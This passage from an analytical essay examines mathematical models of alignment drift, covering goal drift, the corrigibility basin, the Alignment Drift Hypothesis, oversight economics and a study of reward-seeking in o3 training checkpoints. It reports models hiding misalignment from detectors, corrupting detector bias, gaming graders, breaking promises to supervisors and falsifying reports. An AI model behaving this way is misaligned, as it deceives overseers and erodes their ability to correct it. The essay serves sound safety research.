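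Dongre and colleagues tested the idea in two settings. In the first, a model had to keep to three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user pressed harder each time for a chatty style and personal anecdotes. Over eight turns, the running average of D levelled off near 17.5 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 15.0 for the 70-billion-parameter version. In the second, which used the τ-bench benchmark, models played customers who wanted to buy goods or book flights. D stayed within a fairly narrow band and sometimes fell.

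Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered D by up to 30 percent for LLaMA-3.1-8B. They also raised another model's (o1's) ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale. In some cases D began to rise again after a reminder.

These data are evidence against steady decay over about ten turns. They are much weaker evidence that a language model stays in a safe region, because the mathematical model assumes bounded noise, which rules out rare large jumps. A single message or web page might cause a language model to abandon its goal in one turn, and D has no upper limit that would prevent this. Even 1,000 independent turns without such a jump would be compatible with a 0.3 percent chance of one per turn, or about 26 percent over a 100-turn conversation.

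### A runaway regime that the equation does not contain

Carson (2025), in *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*, describes the opposite danger, that a model's reasoning feeds on its own toxic or biased statements. A severity x between 0 and 1 follows

dx = μ(x) dt + σ(x) dB, with μ(x) = α·x·(1 − x) − β·x² + γ.

α measures how strongly severity reinforces itself, β how strongly alignment training suppresses it, and γ how much severity arises spontaneously. According to Carson, severity returns to low values if β is above α. If α is above β, severity keeps rising towards 1 once it passes the threshold (α − β)/(α + β).

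We can check this by finding the equilibria, the points where μ is zero. Collecting terms gives

μ(x) = γ + α·x − (α + β)·x²,

a downward-opening parabola that starts at γ when x = 0. If all three constants are positive, it crosses zero exactly once to the right of x = 0, at

x* = (α + √(α² + 4·γ·(α + β)))/(2·(α + β)).

Below x* severity rises on average, and above x* it falls. So there is one equilibrium, it is always stable, and no threshold separates recovery from escalation. With γ = 0.01, the value in Carson's simulations, the two regimes compare as follows:

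| | α = 1, β = 2 | α = β = 1 | α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime in the paper | Self-correcting | Critical point | Runaway |
| Threshold in the paper | None | 0 | 0.33 |
| Actual equilibrium | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

In the supposed runaway case, severity rises on both sides of 0.33 but stops at 0.67, and it falls if it starts at 0.9. In the self-correcting case, it settles at 0.34 rather than near zero. The behaviour changes gradually as α passes β, and the pull towards the equilibrium does not weaken there, as it would at a true critical point. Severity rises all the way to 1 only if μ(1) = γ − β is at least zero, meaning spontaneous severity is at least as strong as suppression.

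The noise does not create a second regime either. Carson's simulations use σ(x) = 0.05 + 0.1·x, so the most likely state is where μ − ½·(σ²)′ is zero. For α = 2 and β = 1, this is 0.666 instead of 0.672, still the only peak. A model with a tipping point needs a curve that crosses zero more often. For example, under dx/dt = x·(x − 0.3)·(1 − x), severity goes to 0 if it starts below 0.3 and to 1 if it starts above 0.3.

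The worry behind the model may still be justified, since an equilibrium of 0.67 could be well inside the harmful range. But Carson does not fit the equation to any data, so we do not know which values of α, β and γ describe a real language model. He suggests that a long-run distribution with a single peak at low severity might serve as a formal proof that a language model is safe, and that being almost certain to reach a harmful level would be a warning sign. But in his model, severity is certain to reach that level eventually for every choice of the constants, even if the distribution peaks near zero, because the noise never vanishes.

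## Can a potential bound drift across training runs and successor models?

A language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but each training run changes them and each successor replaces them. A system can diverge even if each version lowers its own potential, as with the alternating updates A and B earlier. Bounding drift over a line of models therefore requires a single potential that every version lowers. The best-known argument that such a potential exists is an informal one by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

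### Christiano's basin of attraction

An AI system is *corrigible* if it is willing to let its overseers correct it. Christiano considers systems that help to design their successors, and argues roughly as follows:

1. A system that helps to build its successor tries to give it the aims that it wants the successor to have.
2. An ordinary goal-directed system wants a successor that shares its own aims. If those aims are slightly wrong, the error persists, and later systems may add to it.
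3. A corrigible system wants a successor that shares the overseer's preferences, even if its own picture of them is partly wrong.
4. Even a partly wrong picture includes the fact that the overseer would like the picture to improve.
5. So the picture improves from one system to the next, and a whole neighbourhood of starting points leads to the same place.

If this is right, developers only have to get close enough to corrigibility. Christiano compares successive systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, which is much safer than walking on a balance beam, provided they don't jump to a different part of the landscape. Max Harms, who proposes corrigibility as an AI's only goal, similarly argues that an almost corrigible system would help its developers make it more corrigible, because it does not protect itself against change.

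Step 5 also has to assume that the system and its overseers remove errors faster than new ones arise, because a system may want its picture of the overseers' preferences to improve and still fail to improve it. The potential is then the distance x between that picture and the overseers' actual preferences. The restoring force is the overseers' corrections, made with the system's help, and the disturbance is the error each new generation adds.

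Suppose, as in the running example but with generations as time steps, that each generation removes 10 percent of the error x and adds at most W, and that a system stays corrigible as long as x is at most 10. Then every generation stays corrigible if W is at most 1. Without correction, adding an error of 1 per generation in the same direction takes x past 10 in eleven generations. Christiano's condition about jumping is a limit on W, since one large enough error ends the guarantee.

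Correction may also weaken as the error grows, because a less corrigible system gives less help. Suppose the share of the error removed is 10 percent at x = 0 and falls steadily to zero at x = 10. One generation can then remove at most 0.25, at x = 5. If each generation adds 0.2, an error that starts below about 7.2 settles near 2.8, but one that starts above 7.2 grows without limit. If each adds 0.3, the error grows without limit from any starting point, so there is no basin. The width of the basin therefore depends on how well correction works on systems that are already partly wrong, and we can't infer that from Christiano's argument.

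### Many directions, many ways out

A common objection is that a network can change in millions of directions and has to be pulled back along every one. If each of a million directions independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of lacking a pull, the chance that all of them had one would be about 0.005 percent.

Defenders reply that the directions are not independent. Treating them as independent would also imply that valleys hardly exist, because the ground has to rise in every direction from the bottom. The update x → 0.9·x shrinks every coordinate by the same factor, so it lowers |x|² for any nonzero x, whether there is one dimension or a million.

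The argument depends on whether one mechanism can correct drift in every direction. Gradient descent with small enough steps lowers its loss however many weights there are, but nobody has a loss that measures corrigibility. Correction therefore depends on the vigilance of the overseers and the system itself, and a change to the system can damage that vigilance, the system's wish to stay corrigible, or its concept of corrigibility.

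Defenders answer that a capable system chooses its own modifications and can foresee which ones would damage its values. A person who opposes murder would refuse a pill that made them slightly more willing to kill, especially if more pills were on offer. This is a good reply for changes that the system chooses and understands, but it is weaker for learning, because nobody can foresee what an insight will do to their values before they have it.

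### Flaws that nobody can see

A December 2025 essay, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects that developers can correct only the flaws they can see. It compares them to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builders soon fix the leaks and drag they find in testing, but most of the difficulty lies in working out which problems only a storm would cause, and more lake tests can't help with that.

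An AI system's behaviour may change after it has run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. Similarly, a person may keep up habits that please parents and teachers, then drop them after examining them for the first time. No test of the earlier behaviour would have revealed this. The usual repair, training against examples of a fault, can make the problem worse by removing the visible evidence of the fault without removing its cause.

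The essay discusses two remedies. Developers could keep testing and correcting the system slowly throughout the change in conditions, or they could read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down before answering. According to the essay, neither is likely to help much, because a system that discovers it would rather not be corrected may be capable enough to pass the tests, and many of the relevant thoughts don't occur until the new conditions arrive.

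Readers raised a better counterargument in the comments. A system partly into the new conditions may notice a change in itself and report it while it still wants to. People often lose religious faith in stages, for example, and a pastor may hear about the early doubts. The author agreed that such cases exist but expected many changes to be too quick or too messy to catch. Another reader thought more capable systems would do more of the correcting themselves. According to the essay, however, an AI, like its developers, would mostly be guessing at the effects of conditions it has not yet met.

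The essay concludes that this path is "near guaranteed to fail". That estimate comes from imagining flaws that would pass every test and judging by feel how likely they are, which the essay notes can mislead in both directions. The objection does not depend on the estimate, because the restoring force acts on only part of the error.

### A basin that is thin in places

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* raises the separate problem that the overseer's own preferences may be distorted, for example by a current ideology, by unwillingness to hear counterarguments or by ignorance of what powerful AI makes possible. A corrigible system would then move reliably towards the wrong point. To conclude that the outcome is good, we need a second basin that leads people and AI together from distorted values to better ones. But if that basin exists, a system that tries to learn human values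 directly might benefit from it too, and corrigibility would lose some of its advantage.

One reader replied that corrigibility at least avoids making today's best guess permanent. The essay's author was not convinced, because an overseer with bad views on how to change their mind might make it permanent anyway. Another reader suggested that the basin is "very thin along some dimensions" and very thick along others. On this view, people who take enough care will stay inside it, because good principles of reasoning help uncover their own mistakes. The author doubted humanity would be careful enough, and estimated that at most three people were working full-time on the relevant questions.

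If the basin is thin in one direction, its width elsewhere doesn't help. Suppose a system consists of ten copies of the running example, one for each direction, all with the same pull and normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. If the safe region is |x| ≤ 10 in nine directions and |x| ≤ 1 in the last, the system is eventually outside the region on about 38 percent of steps, nearly always because of the last direction.

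### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal proposed the *Alignment Drift Hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, if developers' alignment tests are fixed and unreliable, an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for systems that look aligned.

They illustrate it with an agent whose long-term memory gradually changes its values. Developers retrain the agents that behave badly, then use lie detectors to find those that hide their intentions. An agent that the detectors catch goes back to being aligned and can drift again later, but one whose drift the detectors miss stays as it is, so undetected agents accumulate over time.

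In the terms used here, the tests supply a measured potential that is flat along the directions they cannot detect. Let v be a visible flaw and h a hidden one, with

v(t+1) = 0.9·v(t) + noise,  h(t+1) = h(t) + noise,

where each noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5. The true potential is v² + h², but developers can measure only v². Their reading settles at an average of 1.32 and gives no cause for alarm. Meanwhile the standard deviation of h grows like 0.5·√t, reaching 5 after 100 steps and 10 after 400. The average wait until |h| exceeds 10 is a little over 400 steps, compared with about 4 × 10^17 for v.

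Random change has no preferred direction in this model, and h leaves the region only because the region is finite. The hypothesis makes the stronger claim that hidden misalignment comes to dominate. Clymer and colleagues support it by comparing an aligned system to a warm pot in a cold room, since both are in special arrangements that random changes would destroy. They also raise the objection that a system that is good at hiding its misalignment is in a special arrangement too, so random change should destroy that as well.

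A two-state model shows what the hypothesis needs. Let q be the chance per modification that an aligned system becomes undetectably misaligned, and r the chance of the reverse. The share of aligned systems then settles at

r/(r + q).

If q and r are equal, half the systems end up aligned. The aligned share falls to 1 percent only if q is 99 times r. Clymer and colleagues suggest that q may be larger because many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. As far as they know, nobody has tested this.

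One of two toy models simulates 10,000 agents that differ in how often they drift and how easily detectors catch them. Detection removes the agents that drift often, so after t steps the remaining ones typically drift about once in t steps. Losses per step then fall roughly as 1/t, and the aligned share declines only with the logarithm of time. The decline is much faster if the initial population has few agents that rarely drift.

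The other model trains four numbers by gradient descent, including the system's alignment and the bias of a detector that scores it. The score cannot exceed 1, so noise lowers its average. With full alignment and 10 percent noise, the average score is about 0.96, but it rises to almost 1 if the detector overrates alignment by 0.2. Training therefore increases the bias, and alignment can then fall without lowering the score. Each correction also increases the bias slightly. Alignment persists in this model if corrupting the detector does enough other damage, for example because the detector relies on representations that the system needs to do its work.

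Clymer and colleagues tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning language models without selecting for alignment and giving them dilemmas between obeying the law and preserving themselves. LLaMA-70B hardly changed. Misalignment in gpt-4o-mini rose and then fell, which the hypothesis does not predict. The test was small and did not examine the part of the hypothesis about unreliable detectors.

Other evidence is also mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose training did not target honesty or harmlessness, writes mostly benign reasoning. Most misaligned behaviour that Clymer and colleagues have seen resembles characters in the training text or something that training rewarded, rather than a goal that a model reached by chance. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current agents, and guess that it will be either inaccurate or harmless for later ones. Detectors may also improve faster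 than models drift into behaviour that the old ones miss, which would keep removing flat directions.

### Oversight against drift

The two-state formula reappears in an economic model. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe alignment by a number τ between 0 and 1 that follows

dτ/dt = T·(1 − τ) − η·m·τ.

T is the share of human time that goes into steering and checking AI. The *measurability gap* m is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check, or zero if that difference is negative. The constant η sets how fast unchecked systems drift. If T and m stay fixed, alignment settles at

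τ* = T/(T + η·m).

Here we do have a Lyapunov function. The distance from τ* shrinks like e^(−(T + η·m)·t), so V = (τ − τ*)² always falls. But V measures the distance from the level where the system settles, which may be far from full alignment. A larger gap m even makes V fall faster, because the system moves more quickly to a worse level. With η = 1, the levels are as follows:

| Oversight effort T | m = 0.1 | m = 0.4 | m = 0.8 |
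|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Keeping τ* at 0.99 requires T to be at least 99·η·m. T cannot exceed 1, so this is impossible once η·m is above about 0.01, even if people spend all their time overseeing AI.

Catalini and colleagues expect m to grow as computing gets cheaper, and they expect people to get worse at checking because they will do fewer of the routine tasks that build expertise. Using AI to check AI would nominally reduce m, but a checker that resembles the system it checks may miss the same errors, which the model represents as a multiplier on η. If AI checking cut m from 0.4 to 0.1 but made η ten times larger, the level for T = 0.1 would fall from 0.20 to 0.09.

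How far we should trust the formula depends on why it has a middle level. An earlier equation for alignment in the same paper has a drift term that does not shrink as τ falls, so with fixed inputs, alignment rises or falls at a constant rate until it reaches 1 or 0. The choice of equation determines whether too little oversight leads to partial or complete misalignment, and Catalini and colleagues fit neither equation to data.

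### When the target moves

So far the intended aims have stayed still. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person with values u, a personal AI assistant whose picture of those values is a, and a set of norms e that best suits current conditions:

du/dt = α·(a − u) + w·(e − u)  
da/dt = λ·(u − a)

The assistant learns the person's values at rate λ and pulls the person back towards its picture with strength α. The person also adapts to current conditions at rate w. If e stays fixed, both u and a converge to it for all positive values of the constants, so a potential exists. If e moves at a constant speed s, they follow it at fixed distances:

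- the person is s·(α + λ)/(λ·w) behind the norms
- the assistant is s·(α + λ + w)/(λ·w) behind the norms
- the assistant is s/λ behind the person

With the default values α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and s = 0.002, these distances are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.02. Without the assistant's pull, the person would be 0.04 behind. If α rises to 0.5, the person ends up 0.24 behind, but the distance between person and assistant stays at 0.02. Someone who measured alignment by comparing the assistant with its user would therefore see no change while both fell further behind.

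The assistant's pull also slows recovery from a sudden change in conditions. The equations imply that the slowest-shrinking part of the error halves in about 14 steps without the pull, 32 steps with α = 0.1 and 89 steps with α = 0.5. In a 150-step simulation with a large shock, Tomašev and colleagues found that the population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while the one with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new norms. They recommend that assistants adapt how strongly they hold to a person's past values.

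Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in the equations it measures the assistant's influence over its user, so the result is not an argument against alignment in the usual sense. The model also assumes that a best set of norms exists at any time and that people are drawn towards it. If people are instead drawn towards worse norms, an assistant that held them back would do good.

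### A drift threshold for self-improvement

SAHOO, whose drift index appeared earlier as an alignment potential, includes an experiment and a bound. The index compares each answer with the model's first one, giving the most weight to changes in meaning (0.38) and the least to changes in vocabulary (0.12). SAHOO sets these weights and the threshold of 0.44 to match human labels of drift on a small set of calibration tasks.

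In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open language model, revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles each. After every cycle, the program wrote a new prompt that pointed out faults, without changing the model's weights.

| | Quality, first to last | Average drift index | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 → 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| School maths | 0.689 → 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
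| Truthful answers | 0.678 → 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the broken constraints were fabrications. The averages are below the 0.44 threshold, but the index varied between tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.12. If it was roughly normally distributed, nearly one task in five exceeded the threshold. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that unmonitored self-improvement would drift more, but they did not run an unmonitored version for comparison. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5 percent and about 91 percent.

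The bound has the same form as the running example. If D is the drift index and μ the average gain in quality per cycle, Sahoo and colleagues assume that

E[D(next)] ≈ L·E[D] + L·μ,

so that D settles at L·μ/(1 − L) when L is below 1. They define L as a limit on how much the index can change when quality changes. That justifies only the weaker statement that D rises by at most L times the change in quality. It gives no reason for the old drift to shrink.

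For example, let L be 0.5 and quality rise by 0.01 per cycle for 50 cycles. The weaker statement allows D to rise by 0.25, while under the recurrence, D settles at 0.01. The recurrence assumes a restoring force, which a Lyapunov argument would have to prove exists.

Even a proven bound on D would limit only the distance from the first answer. Correcting a badly wrong first answer increases D, and a model that was misaligned from the start can keep D near zero. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the problem of initial misalignment, and add that a system designed to evade the index might succeed.

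### What anyone has measured

None of these models has measured values for all the quantities that a bound would need:

| Model | Quantities needed | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility basin | Share of error removed per generation, new error added, width of the basin in its thinnest direction | No measurements |
| Alignment Drift Hypothesis | Chances of becoming undetectably misaligned and of returning (q and r) | The small test by Clymer and colleagues, which estimates neither |
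| Oversight against drift | T, η and m | Illustrative values from Catalini and colleagues |
| Moving norms | α, λ, w and s | Values that Tomašev and colleagues assumed for simulations |
| SAHOO | L and μ | Drift and quality scores for one model, but no estimate of L |

Researchers could estimate λ by recording how quickly an assistant updates its picture of its user after the user changes, and they could estimate T and m from surveys of how people work. But q is harder to measure because it concerns failures that every available test misses. Researchers can measure it only where they know the truth by other means, for instance in models they have deliberately made misaligned.

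### Which way training pushes

A bound also depends on whether the changes are random or tend in one direction. If the hidden flaw h moves by an extra 0.1 per step in one direction, its average reaches 10 after 100 steps, whereas random change alone would give it a standard deviation of only 5.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of such a direction in reinforcement learning, where a *grader* scores a model's outputs and training reinforces what scores well. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that wants to do what its developers intend behaves identically to one that wants a high score, so the training objective is flat along the line between them.

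To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believe about the grader:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
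3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour. The more the behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the more the model is *reward-seeking*.

Swapping the preferences matters because a model given only the grader's preferences may infer that users share them. As a check, the team trained three models, each to please a known authority, and the method usually identified that authority correctly. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

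They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The preferences were about harmless programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. This increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations but smaller and less certain in the other two. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities.

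In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could not complete its task without it:

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent |

When the late checkpoint believed the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest than the earlier one. A developer who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that training had improved it. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

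These results come from one training run and from checkpoints that OpenAI had not yet trained for safety, so they don't show how released models behave. The documents may also favour one authority in some unnoticed way. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, and found none that accounted for the trend.

The result matters for Christiano's argument because training is supposed to supply part of the restoring force. In this run, training pulled the model towards the grader's approval, which matches the overseer's preferences only as far as the grader represents them. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), warns that training against bad behaviour may not remove the problem, because it could teach a model more about what graders reward without changing its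 underlying preferences.

Contrastive tests reveal part of this hidden direction, so developers could use them to track it during training. If developers also trained models to score well on the tests, the tests would become another fixed metric, and the concern in the Alignment Drift Hypothesis would apply to them too.
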